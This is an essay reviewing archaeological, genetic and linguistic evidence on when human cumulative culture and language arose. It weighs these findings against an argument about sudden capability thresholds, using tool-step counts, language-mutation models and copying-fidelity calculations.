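| Stone tools at Lomekwi, Kenya | 3.3 million years ago | 400,000 years |
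| Oldowan flakes and cores | 2.9 million years ago | 1.1 million years |
| Acheulean handaxes | 1.76 million years ago | about 1.4 million years |
| Middle Stone Age toolkits | about 300,000 years ago | about 290,000 years |
| Farming | about 11,000 years ago | |

Oldowan toolmakers held a stone in one hand and knocked sharp flakes off it with a second stone. Cut marks on animal bones show that they used the flakes for butchery. In 2025 David Braun and colleagues described Oldowan tools from Namorotukunan, Kenya, that date from 2.75 to 2.44 million years ago and show little change in technique over those 300,000 years. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* applied statistical models to the dates of African sites and found no sign that hominins forgot how to make stone tools between 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago.

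Acheulean toolmakers also struck large flakes and worked stones on both faces into handaxes and cleavers. Among their later additions, Key lists bone tools by 1.5 million years ago (which Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues reported from Olduvai Gorge in 2025), barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago, and wooden spears and digging sticks by at least 400,000 years ago. The long plateaus also partly reflect how archaeologists sort tools. Paige points out that they have never defined "Oldowan" and "Acheulean" in a standard way, so each name covers some variation. Even so, the known additions are hundreds of thousands of years apart.

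Early toolmakers may not have had cumulative culture. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) argues that individuals could have worked out the techniques for themselves. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) finds that the danger, time and material involved in toolmaking are only weak evidence that Oldowan or early Acheulean toolmakers copied know-how from each other. Paige cites contrary evidence from Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2015), who found that modern volunteers made sharp flakes more efficiently the more teaching they received. This is good evidence that teaching would have helped hominins, but not that they taught each other. If each generation mostly reinvented its tools, that would be enough to explain a plateau of a million years.

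Paige suggests a different reason for plateaus. Tools may become as difficult as learners can manage, so that further progress requires something else, such as a longer childhood or better teaching. This explanation fits the idea of a threshold better.

### Fire, prepared cores and handles

Key considers the use of fire possible between 1.5 and 1 million years ago and certain by 780,000 years ago. Making fire is a separate skill from keeping a natural fire alight. Rob Davis, Nick Ashton and colleagues (2025) reported heated sediment, fire-cracked handaxes and two fragments of iron pyrite at Barnham in England, all about 400,000 years old. Pyrite sparks when struck with flint and is rare in that area, so people probably carried it there to light fires. *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) dates regular fire use, which implies reliable fire lighting, to the Middle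 Stone Age, the African period from about 300,000 to 30,000 years ago. On these dates, fire use went from occasional to routine over roughly half a million years or more.

Prepared-core toolmaking is the most distinctive technique of the Middle Stone Age. The toolmaker shapes a block of stone so that one more blow will detach a flake of roughly the intended form. The best-known variety is Levallois. Key dates it to between 320,000 and 280,000 years ago in South Africa and Kenya, but he finds planned production of large flakes in South Africa from about 900,000 years ago and Levallois-like methods for making handaxes by 400,000 years ago. *Deep-rooted Indian Middle Palaeolithic* cites evidence that similar techniques developed gradually out of local handaxe traditions in Africa, Europe and India, and among different species of hominin. This would be surprising if the technique had depended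 on a change in the brain that occurred in only one population.

Hafting means fixing a stone to a handle, usually with bindings or glue. It was common in the Middle Stone Age. Jayne Wilkins and colleagues (2012) argued that some stone points from Kathu Pan in South Africa had tipped spears about 500,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* counts hafting among the earliest evidence of cumulative culture because it's extremely hard to learn by watching alone. The maker has to prepare several parts separately before joining them, and making the glue is a separate skill.

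### Counting the steps in a tool

Paige and Perreault (2024) made the most systematic attempt to determine when cumulative culture began. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, they asked when stone tools became more complex than toolmakers could have managed without cumulative culture.

They measured complexity in procedural units, which are distinct steps in making a tool. Paige's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the analysis, lists 33, including striking with a hard hammer, turning the core, grinding an edge and heating the stone to make it flake better. Paige read published descriptions of each site and marked every step as present or absent, following a written codebook so that someone else could repeat the work. A step counts once however many times the toolmaker performed it. The published study covered 62 toolmaking sequences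 from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*.

Paige and Perreault then needed to know how many steps are achievable without cumulative culture. Paige's thesis describes these comparisons:

- Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps.
- Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, make brush-tipped sticks for catching termites. They fray the end, split the stick, separate the fibres, trim the length, strip off leaves and later straighten the brush, for a total of six.
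- In an experiment by Mark Moore and Yinika Perston, a skilled knapper removed flakes from suitable points chosen at random, with no tool in mind. Some of the results looked like handaxes or prepared cores, and the longest sequence had five steps.

The published paper also drew on experiments with inexperienced human knappers, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Together, the baselines ranged from one to six steps.

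Before 1.8 million years ago, toolmaking sequences stayed within that range. Sequences from 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago had four to seven steps, which was at most slightly above the baselines, and later ones had five to eighteen. Paige and Perreault date cumulative culture to about 600,000 years ago, near the beginning of the Middle Pleistocene, because tools first became significantly more complex than the baselines then and their complexity began to rise rapidly. According to ASU News, hearths, domestic spaces and wooden structures appear in the same period. Cumulative culture may predate the split between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, in which case both inherited the capacity for it.

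The rise in complexity is more certain than its date. In the thesis, Paige used the same unit and similar baselines but dated the point where tools exceeded them to about 1.8 million years ago. The dates differ largely because of the weight given to a tool sequence from Nyabusosi in Uganda, which had seven steps, one more than the chimpanzees' termite brush. If one step above the baseline is enough, cumulative culture could be a million years older. It is also debatable whether fraying a stick and removing a flake should count as equal steps.

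Paige tested for acceleration by dividing the past into 100,000-year intervals and recording how far each one raised the previous maximum number of steps. He fitted a model that assumed exactly one shift in the rate of increase, and the best estimates for its date fell between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he allowed for errors in the dates and counts, the range widened to between 2.71 million and 40,000 years ago, and the estimated rates before and after the shift overlapped. Only 12 of his 56 sequences were older than about 770,000 years, so he reran the analysis with the recent sites thinned out to match. The shift could then have happened at almost any point in the record, although it was still most likely to have happened in the past million years.

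Paige recorded which of 21 kinds of tool and core were present at 1,195 sites and could not rule out that variety had increased at a steady rate from the beginning. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* found that actions were nested inside one another more deeply in Acheulean toolmaking than in Oldowan. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counted four nested levels of action in removing an Oldowan flake and six in removing a late Acheulean one. *Complexity and technological evolution*, a general review, found no dataset adequate to test whether technology grows more complex.

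Paige and Perreault accept that earlier hominins may have had cumulative culture in social life or foraging that left no trace, so 600,000 years ago is better read as the latest date by which it began than as its starting point. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, reached a similar date by a different method. They assessed what kind of teaching or observation each of 103 cultural traits from the Palaeolithic (the Old Stone Age) would have needed to survive from one generation to the next. They conclude that hominins could explain things to each other openly, perhaps with gestures and speech, by at least 600,000 years ago. They acknowledge that relying on modern archaeologists' judgements of what is hard to learn biases their method, so their result adds only modest support for the date.

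Even the latest of these dates is awkward for the culture version of the argument. If culture began to accumulate 600,000 years ago, hominins crossed the threshold some 590,000 years before anyone farmed, so any growth the crossing started was very slow at first.

### The case for a human revolution

Some archaeologists have argued for a much later and sharper change. Richard Klein, of Stanford University, held that anatomically modern people behaved much like Neanderthals until about 50,000 years ago. Art, ornaments, carefully shaped bone tools and elaborate burials then became common, and *Homo sapiens* spread across Eurasia. Klein attributed this to a genetic mutation that reorganised the brain without changing the skull, and that may have made fully modern language possible. His theory is the closest in archaeology to the design version of the argument. It is hard to test because fossils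 would not show the change.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that the change looked sudden because researchers had focused on Europe. *Homo sapiens* arrived there with habits developed elsewhere, so the European record changed abruptly. In Africa, McBrearty and Brooks found the supposed signs of the revolution scattered across different sites, with many signs appearing tens of thousands of years earlier than in Europe. Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will returned to the question in 2023 with two more decades of finds and still saw no single package of modern behaviour.

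Sterelny and Hiscock, who draw on that work, describe a basic set of skills that spread widely across Africa early in the Middle Stone Age: prepared cores, hafting and stone from distant sources. Many other innovations came later, appeared in one region, lasted some thousands of years and then vanished. Examples of both kinds are spread over more than 200,000 years:

| Find | Approximate date |
|---|---|
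| Pigments at Olorgesailie, Kenya | 300,000 years ago |
| Heat-treated stone at Pinnacle Point, South Africa | 160,000 years ago |
| Shell beads at Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | 142,000 years ago |
| Ostrich-egg flasks at Varsche River, South Africa | 90,000 to 80,000 years ago |
| Still Bay spearheads, beads and bone carving, southern Africa | 75,000 to 70,000 years ago |

The disappearances are harder for Klein's theory to explain than the early dates. Once a useful mutation had spread through a population, its effects should have lasted. People at Varsche River made the flasks and a distinctive kind of heat-treated stone for about 10,000 years, but then their tools became like those at neighbouring sites. The Howiesons Poort people of southern Africa used different beads and weapons from the Still Bay people before them. These changes look more like local traditions coming and going than the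 effects of a new kind of mind.

Colagè and d'Errico do, however, cite a test by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel which found that symbolic objects really became more common after 45,000 years ago, and don't just seem to because younger objects survive better. But this doesn't mean that people gained a new ability at that date. Colagè and d'Errico also cite work which found that present-day African foragers, who have the same mental abilities as other living people, would leave very little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. And in 2026 Adhi Agus Oktaviana, Maxime Aubert and colleagues published a minimum age of 67,800 years for a hand stencil in a cave on an island off Sulawesi, Indonesia. If *Homo sapiens* made it, people had carried the practice of marking walls a long way from Africa well before Klein's date.

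Sterelny and Hiscock not only reject a late revolution but also doubt that the Middle Stone Age required any improvement in individual minds. Its main techniques all have older precursors, which they argue were rare for economic reasons. A new tool is hard to obtain while only a few people can make it, children get few chances to play with it, and the skill can be lost after a couple of unlucky deaths. They argue that social causes are sufficient, but concede that changes in the brain may also have contributed. Ruling that out would take a different kind of evidence.

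### Neanderthals

Paige found no significant difference in complexity between toolmaking by *Homo sapiens* and toolmaking by Neanderthals and their close relatives *Homo heidelbergensis*. If one late change in the *Homo sapiens* brain was decisive, Neanderthal tools should be clearly simpler. Six toolmaking sequences from Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5. Eleven *Homo sapiens* sequences from before 12,000 years ago had 7 to 15 steps, with a median of 10. With so few sequences, Paige could have missed a moderate difference, and *Homo sapiens* made the most complex tools in the sample.

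Neanderthals also used pigments. In 2025 Francesco d'Errico and colleagues described pieces of ochre from Neanderthal sites in Crimea, including one that its owner had sharpened more than once, like a crayon. Sterelny and Hiscock say the gap between the two groups has been narrowing as archaeologists learn more, and that most remaining differences are matters of degree. They think Neanderthals innovated less because they lived in smaller and more isolated groups, needed more food per person and had little surplus time. Neanderthal children also show signs of having gone hungry, which would have left them less time to learn by play. These causes are plausible, but Sterelny and Hiscock call much of the evidence for them suggestive.

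### The same brains in denser populations

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) offered an explanation for the patchy African record that requires no change in the brain. They simulated many groups of people who learn a skill by copying its best practitioners. Most learners do slightly worse than the person they copy, but a few do better. In a small, isolated group, the rare improvements are too few to make up for the losses, so the skill declines. With more people in contact, somebody is more likely to surpass the current best, and everyone else can then copy them. Powell and colleagues found that either denser populations or more migration between groups let people maintain more complex skills. (This builds on an earlier model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich.)

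They then estimated from genetic data that Europe about 45,000 years ago, when the Upper Palaeolithic began there, had a population density similar to that of sub-Saharan Africa roughly 45,000 years earlier, when signs of modern behaviour first appeared there. Two populations with the same kind of brain could therefore have passed the same threshold at very different times. In the model, a population that thins out or breaks up can also lose skills it had gained.

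Inferring ancient densities from genes requires many assumptions. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) also disputed the wider claim, arguing that population size does not reliably predict how complex toolkits are among recent traditional societies. Sterelny and Hiscock think that contact between groups matters more than density. Great ape groups are closed to each other, so higher density would mainly lead to more fighting. Human foragers move between groups and gather for rituals and exchange, but this contact depends on kinship terms, shared rituals and other products of culture. If so, contact between groups was both a cause and an effect of accumulating culture.

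A growing stock of techniques can also speed up invention by itself. Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, gives the example of string. People might first twist it for snares and then try using it for nets, bows, fire drills, bags and fitted clothes. The more plants they know, the more likely it is that one will have good fibres or a sticky sap. People would then innovate faster and faster with unchanged brains, because they start with more techniques and materials to combine.

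These accounts keep premise 3's idea of a threshold but place it in the population or the stock of skills rather than in the brain. They also explain why a large-brained species could go so long with little change in its tools or behaviour.

### The lag between modern brains and farming

The length of that wait depends on what counts as a modern brain. The people of Jebel Irhoud had brains of modern volume about 300,000 years ago, some 290,000 years before farming. Sterelny and Hiscock note that the full set of *Homo sapiens* features, including a globular skull, a small face and a chin, doesn't appear in the fossil record until perhaps 200,000 years later, which shortens the wait to about 90,000 years. The strictest standard is the fully modern brain shape, which Neubauer found only in fossils younger than 35,000 years. By that standard the wait was still 24,000 years, more than twice the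 time since farming began.

Farming does not look like the result of a new mutation either. People took it up independently in southwest Asia, China, New Guinea and the Americas within several thousand years of each other, although their ancestors had been apart for tens of thousands of years. A gene could hardly have spread among them all in time. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger (2001) proposed that the climate had prevented farming earlier. During the last ice age, the climate was dry and changed too abruptly for crops to be dependable, and low carbon dioxide slowed plant growth. The climate became warmer and much steadier about 11,600 years ago.

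Climate can't be the whole explanation, because the world had also been warm between roughly 130,000 and 115,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* already existed then, with brains as large as today's, but nobody is known to have farmed. People at the end of the ice age had something those earlier people lacked, possibly a genetic change, but equally possibly 100,000 more years of accumulated skills, such as storing food and processing wild grain, along with more people to pass them on.

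### Sudden by which measure

How quickly humans appear to have advanced depends greatly on what one measures. Stone tools show the most gradual change. In Paige's sample, the median toolmaking sequence had 5 steps before about 800,000 years ago, 10 between then and the end of the ice age, and 11.5 since. Stone is a poor measure of technology in this last period, because people had begun to put their ingenuity into pottery, metal and buildings.

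Population rose much more sharply. Estimates for the start of farming are rough, but 5 million people is typical. The total reached 1 billion around 1800 and 8 billion in 2022. On average, it doubled about every 1,500 years before 1800 and about every 75 years since then.

Energy use rose even more steeply. Worldwide, the average person today gets about 100 watts from food and uses around 2,400 more from fuels and electricity. Across the whole population, that is roughly 20,000 times the energy available to the first farmers, assuming they burned as much energy in firewood as they ate. Most of the increase came in the past two centuries, after coal came into wide use.

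How sudden the change looks depends as much on the time scale as on what is measured. On a chart of the seven million years since hominins split from chimpanzees, the 11,000 years since farming began would take up the last sixth of one per cent, and the rise would look vertical. But someone living at almost any point in those 11,000 years would have noticed little change in a lifetime.

By the standards of genetic evolution, though, this was fast. At 27 years to a generation, only about 400 generations separate the first farmers from the Moon landing. Under the formula that Du and colleagues used for ordinary selection, the brain would grow by only about 0.7% in that time, so the part of the record that best supports premise 2 is a period in which the brain hardly grew, if it grew at all. Human power therefore grew even more out of proportion to the brain than Yudkowsky's comparison with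 chimpanzees suggests, but brain size was not what was growing towards a threshold in those last few thousand years.

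## Whether language arrived in one step

Language is the most commonly named candidate for the threshold in premise 3. Klein thought that the late mutation he proposed might have made fully modern language possible. If language did come from one small change in the brain, it would be a real example supporting the design version of the argument.

"Language" covers several abilities that could have evolved at different times. One is the use of symbols, such as words, which stand for things by convention. Another is combination, in which the meaning of a phrase like "bad dancer" depends on its parts and their arrangement. A third is recursive syntax, a form of combination in which a rule can apply to its own output. English speakers can put "great" in front of "grandmother", then add another "great" to the result, and so on without limit. Evidence about the origin of one ability may not apply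 to the others.

### Merge

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that recursive syntax needs only one operation, which they call Merge. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014) describes Merge as taking two units and making a set of them. From "the" and "apples" it makes {the, apples}, and from that set and "ate" it makes {ate, {the, apples}}. Merge can also reuse a unit from inside a set. In "guess what boys eat", the word "what" both introduces the question and stands for the thing eaten. Merge joins {boys, {eat, what}} with the "what" inside it to make {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}, and speakers pronounce only the first "what".

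Chomsky, Berwick and others wrote that essay, which treats most of the other machinery of language, such as hearing, as much older. They conclude that language arose in a "single, rapid, emergent event", and that art, cities and the Moon landing followed within a remarkably short time. This is very close to the design version of premise 3. But they date the first undisputed symbolic objects to about 100,000 years ago, so that short time includes some 90,000 years without farming.

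In their book *Why Only Us* (2016), Berwick and Chomsky attribute Merge to a single mutation because they think it could not have existed in partial form. Merge puts phrases inside phrases, so sentences have no maximum length. Raising a limit from two words to three, and then to four, never removes the limit, so they see no series of small steps that could lead to Merge. They also hold that Merge first helped people think, and only later helped them communicate. This avoids the difficulty that the first person with Merge would have had nobody to talk to.

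Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that an operation can be indivisible in a linguist's notation and still depend on many genes and brain circuits. The single-step argument would also imply that walking on two legs needed only one mutation, since half-bipedalism is just as hard to imagine. They know of no case in which one mutation produced a new behaviour. Also, the infinity is a property of the rule, not of anyone's actual speech. People can follow "the cat the dog chased escaped", but most lose track if "the dog" gets its own relative clause. A brain could have gradually become better at such sentences.

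Martins and Boeckx also suggest that language may have passed through a halfway stage. Hominins could first join separate units (external Merge) and only later reuse units from inside a phrase (internal Merge), which Martins and Boeckx think takes more memory. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, answer that Merge only forms a set, so restricting it to either use would take an extra rule and make it more complicated than unrestricted Merge. They add that the ranking of grammars behind the proposal applies to strings of words in a fixed order, whereas the sets that Merge builds have no order.

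These objections weaken the two-stage proposal, but in making them Berwick and Chomsky concede that the number of evolutionary steps can't be inferred from an operation's formal simplicity, and that many steps in the evolution of language came before Merge. Their remaining argument is that one step is the simplest hypothesis and that anyone who proposes more needs a reason. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* disputes the claim of simplicity too, arguing that pairing, recursion and movement are separate properties that linguists have grouped under the single term Merge.

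### One large mutation or several small ones

Berwick and Chomsky also argued that there was too little time for several mutations to arise and spread. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) tested this argument while accepting the rest of the theory, including a window of about 100,000 years and a small population. They asked separately how often a mutation of a given size occurs and how likely it is to spread to everyone once it has occurred.

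They measured size by the selection coefficient *s*. Carriers of a mutation have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other people, so *s* = 1 means twice as many. Even a helpful mutation usually disappears by chance while only a few people carry it. If one person in a population of *N* has it, its chance of taking over is approximately:

(1 − e^(−2*s*/(2+*s*))) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*/(2+*s*)))

With 1,500 people and an *s* of 0.01 or more, the bottom line is almost exactly 1, so only the top line matters.

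For the frequency of mutations, de Boer and colleagues assumed that the population was already well adapted, so few variants could improve on it. A result from extreme value theory then says that the share of helpful mutations with a gain of at least *s* is e^(−*αs*). They set *α* at 30, which makes the average gain about 3%. The two formulas give these values:

| Gain in offspring (*s*) | Chance of spreading to everyone | Helpful mutations at least this large |
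|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 | 49% | 1 in 10 trillion |

A mutation that doubles its carrier's number of offspring is about five times as likely to spread as one that increases it by 10%, but mutations with the larger effect are about 500 billion times rarer.

Finally, de Boer and colleagues simulated the whole process, drawing successful mutations at random and adding up their gains until the total reached 1. They ruled out a single step as too unlikely. By their formulas, the average successful mutation adds about 0.06, so reaching the total takes around 16 of them. Nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, between 0.1 and 0.4. Several mutations can spread at once, and if chance removes a small one, a similar one can arise later, so time was not the obstacle that Berwick and Chomsky had supposed.

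The value of *α* comes from a small set of data on a virus, because nobody has such measurements for humans. The virus data suggested values between 37 and 53, and de Boer and colleagues chose 30 to avoid biasing the calculation against large mutations. The assumed total gain matters more. By the same formulas, about one successful mutation in five adds at least 10%. If Merge at first gave its carriers only that much, a single mutation would be unremarkable, and the enormous consequences could have come later. The calculation therefore counts against a mutation with an enormous immediate benefit, which Bolhuis and colleagues seem to mean by a large competitive advantage. It doesn't rule out a mutation with a modest initial benefit that later mattered a great deal, and that possibility is enough for the argument about AI.

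The gradual account also has a difficulty if each step helped mainly with communication. The first carriers of such a step would have gained little from it, and de Boer and colleagues found that its chance of spreading then falls dramatically.

### A date from population splits

Children from any population can learn any human language. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues infer from this in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025) that the capacity existed before the ancestors of living people first divided. Geneticists generally place the first division between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else. Miyagawa and colleagues took medians of 15 estimates of its date and arrived at about 135,000 years ago.

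Miyagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their date is only the latest possible one, and the capacity for language could be much older. The date of the split is also uncertain, with ranges in the 15 studies running from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. Miyagawa and colleagues dismiss an earlier estimate of 300,000 years as implausible. The inference also requires that the two groups stopped having children together after the split, since otherwise a useful mutation could have spread from one to the other. Martins and Boeckx cite models in which several African populations contributed to *Homo sapiens*, which makes a clean first split less likely.

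Miyagawa and colleagues propose that language triggered the symbolic behaviour that became widespread about 100,000 years ago. By their dating, the capacity for language came at least 35,000 years before this supposed effect. The shell beads from Bizmoune Cave are about 142,000 years old, which is earlier than the group's date for language, although the group would presumably count them among the sporadic early cases of symbolic behaviour. Miyagawa and colleagues also infer from the archaeological record that only *Homo sapiens* had language, which other researchers dispute.

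### Neanderthal throats and ears

Dediu and Levinson argue in *On the antiquity of language* (2013) that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and language, which would make both at least half a million years old. If they are right, Merge could not be what set *Homo sapiens* apart.

Anatomy has not settled whether language arrived in one step. An early computer reconstruction of a Neanderthal vocal tract could not produce the vowels [a], [i] and [u], according to *Evolution of the human tongue and emergence of speech biomechanics*. Louis-Jean Boë and colleagues later found that Neanderthals could make the full human range of vowels, but *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* rejects the finding because their method used the tongue shapes of living adults and would have given the same result for any vocal tract. Missing vowels would not have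 prevented speech, because people could communicate with a nonhuman vocal tract, with somewhat more errors, as *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* points out in reply to Bolhuis and colleagues. A vocal tract capable of speech also doesn't prove that its owner had anything like syntax.

Fossil ears are even less informative. *Auditory thresholds compatible with optimal speech reception* reports measurements showing that the outer and middle ears of chimpanzees and bonobos transmit sound at speech frequencies better than human ears do. A Neanderthal ear suited to those frequencies is therefore not evidence of language.

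### FOXP2

For some years, the gene FOXP2 seemed to offer direct evidence of a recent mutation for language. People with one damaged copy can have serious language difficulties despite normal general intelligence. The human protein also differs from the chimpanzee version at two amino acids. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues examined part of the gene in 20 people and concluded that natural selection had spread a new version through *Homo sapiens* within the past 200,000 years.

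In 2007 Johannes Krause and colleagues found both amino acid changes in Neanderthals, whose ancestors had separated from ours much earlier. Researchers then looked for another target of the supposed selection, and in 2013 Tomislav Maricic and colleagues proposed a nearby change that affects how a regulatory protein binds to the gene.

Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues repeated the original test on much more data in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018). The test uses Tajima's *D*, a statistic that is negative when a stretch of DNA has unusually many rare variants. Recent selection can cause this, but so can a population's history, so they compared FOXP2 with the rest of the genome. In 53 people from around the world, *D* was −1.305, within the lowest 5% of values, which suggested selection. But when they tested Africans and non-Africans separately,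 the values were −0.57 and −0.66, and neither was unusual. The signal had come from combining people of different ancestry, most of them Eurasian, in one sample, as Enard's team had also done.

Later evidence also counted against Maricic's proposal. Atkinson and colleagues found the older version of that variant at a frequency of 43% among the ǂKhomani San of South Africa, who have language like everyone else, so the newer version cannot be essential for it. A test for selection that acted more than 200,000 years ago was inconclusive.

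FOXP2 still matters for speech, since people with damaged copies have trouble speaking. But it is only one of many contributing genes, like those that raise the number of neurons, and it is no longer evidence for a recent, decisive mutation. Bolhuis and colleagues had never relied on it for their argument.

### Combined calls in bonobos and chimpanzees

Apes may have some ability to combine signals. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for pairs of calls in which one call changes the meaning of the other. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Berthet noted 300 details of the situation for each of 700 recordings, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The team used these details to map the calls, placing those from similar situations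 close together. They then compared each pair with its parts. Four pairs had meanings related to those of their parts, and in three of them the meaning was more than the parts' meanings added together. Bonobos use one of the three, a peep followed by a whistle, in tense moments such as sex or displays of dominance.

The method is new, and other explanations are possible. The linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested to Scientific American that the bonobo pairs might be idioms, like "break a leg". Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, raises a similar problem. English speakers who have never heard "bad mopper" understand it at once, so they must be applying a rule. Nobody has found a general rule behind the pairs, which the bonobos could have learned one at a time.

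The evidence for chimpanzees has the same weakness. In 2025 Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues compared the situations in which chimpanzees use pairs of calls with those in which they use each call alone. They identified two ways in which a pair's meaning might depend on its parts, but Klinedinst finds only one pair that clearly fits each. In an earlier playback experiment described by The New York Times (2025), chimpanzees that heard only one call of a two-call snake alarm glanced over for a few seconds, while some that heard both leapt into a tree. Klinedinst notes that such a pair could be two separate messages, a warning of danger and a call for help, that listeners combine.

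Townsend infers that human ancestors were already combining calls at least 7 million years ago. That is plausible if the results hold up, but *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning* (Le Floch, Girard-Buttoz and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of something similar in sooty mangabeys, which are monkeys. The ability could be older than apes or could have evolved more than once. Either way, combining calls would not be the threshold that humans crossed. Recursion still could be, because these studies have not shown an ape using a pair of calls as part of a larger phrase.

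### Implications for a threshold

If Berwick and Chomsky are right that a mutation caused a small rewiring of the brain that removed a limit on what a mind could express, this is the best example for the design version. Premise 4 would also be stronger, because a rule that applies to its own output does not depend on a primate brain. But because farming began so long afterward, the mutation would explain why human power could rise, but not why it rose when it did.

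The evidence leans only slightly towards a more gradual origin, because much of it consists of failures to confirm that language arrived in one step. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, treat language as a combination of several capacities, each with its own evolutionary history, and give culture a role alongside biology. A threshold could still exist on this account if the capacities achieved little until the last of them was good enough, which is one of the possibilities that Yudkowsky and Soares list. De Boer and colleagues' calculation doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that each mutation helps by itself and that the gains add up. But in that case the final change would be decisive only because of all the earlier ones, which fits poorly with the claim that a few changes to an ape's brain were enough.

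A gradual origin of language is easier to reconcile with the culture version. Small improvements in language would have let people explain skills to each other more accurately, and what they passed on could then have changed abruptly without any further change in their brains.

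## When culture begins to accumulate

If the culture version of the argument is right, people must owe much of their ability to what they learn from others. AI Impacts' question about how far individual humans surpass apes on cognitive tests is directly relevant to this claim.

### Toddlers, apes and stranded explorers

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The set had 16 tasks, according to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a tool. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and copying a solution the experimenter had demonstrated.

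| Group | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks involving objects, but about twice as well on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. They proposed that children start out with special skills for learning from others, which then give them access to what their group knows.

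The tie on the physical tasks is weaker evidence of equal ability than it looks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests barely separate apes from monkeys and ravens, they could also fail to detect a real difference between apes and children. The children also had the advantage of being tested by members of their own species. But they were only two years old. Adults would do far better on the physical tasks, though nobody can say how much of the improvement comes from a maturing brain and how much from years of language, counting and practice with other people's tools.

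In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist whose model Powell and colleagues built on, describes adults with modern brains and European educations who lacked local knowledge. Arctic sea ice trapped Sir John Franklin's ships near King William Island in 1846. The 105 men who abandoned them in 1848 all died, in an area where the Netsilik Inuit hunted seals, built snow houses and sewed warm clothing. Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861 and began eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour. The Yandruwandha's preparation removes most of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills left out some of the steps, grew weaker while eating large amounts of it, and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

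Henrich picked cases in which the explorers failed, and a hundred sailors in one place would have been hard to feed by any method. Still, the explorers were capable adults with every reason to solve the problem, and in the time they had they could not reinvent what local people had developed over many generations. The brain matters too, because King could live among the Yandruwandha and eat as they did, while no ape could have learned to prepare nardoo by watching them. The human advantage seems to lie partly in shared knowledge and partly in a brain that can absorb it, but this doesn't explain why the knowledge grew so much in one species.

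### How faithfully people copy

Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, which holds each improvement in place until someone adds the next. Whether the ratchet holds depends on copying fidelity, *f*, the chance that a skill passes intact from one person to another. Suppose that one person has a skill and each holder passes it to one learner. The first learner acquires it with probability *f*, the second with probability *f*², and so on, so the number of people who ever have it is, on average:

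1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1/(1 − *f*)

The same sum, with *k* in place of *f*, gives the number of neutrons in a uranium pile below the critical point. When *f* is close to 1, a small rise in fidelity makes a skill last far longer. But this isn't a threshold yet, because *f* can't exceed 1 and the total is finite at every value below 1.

A threshold appears once people also improve what they copy. Suppose each person who has a skill has a 2% chance of producing an improved version, which then passes from person to person as a separate skill.

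| Copying fidelity | People who hold the skill before it is lost | Improved versions it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 |

Below 0.98, a skill usually disappears before anyone improves it, and the culture stays small. New inventions can keep the culture from vanishing, much as an outside supply of neutrons keeps a nuclear pile active below the critical point. Above 0.98, each skill leaves more than one successor on average, so the stock of skills keeps growing. An increase from 0.97 to 0.99 would therefore be enough to make a small culture start accumulating skills. The critical value is the point at which people add skills as fast as they lose them, so it depends on the rate of improvement.

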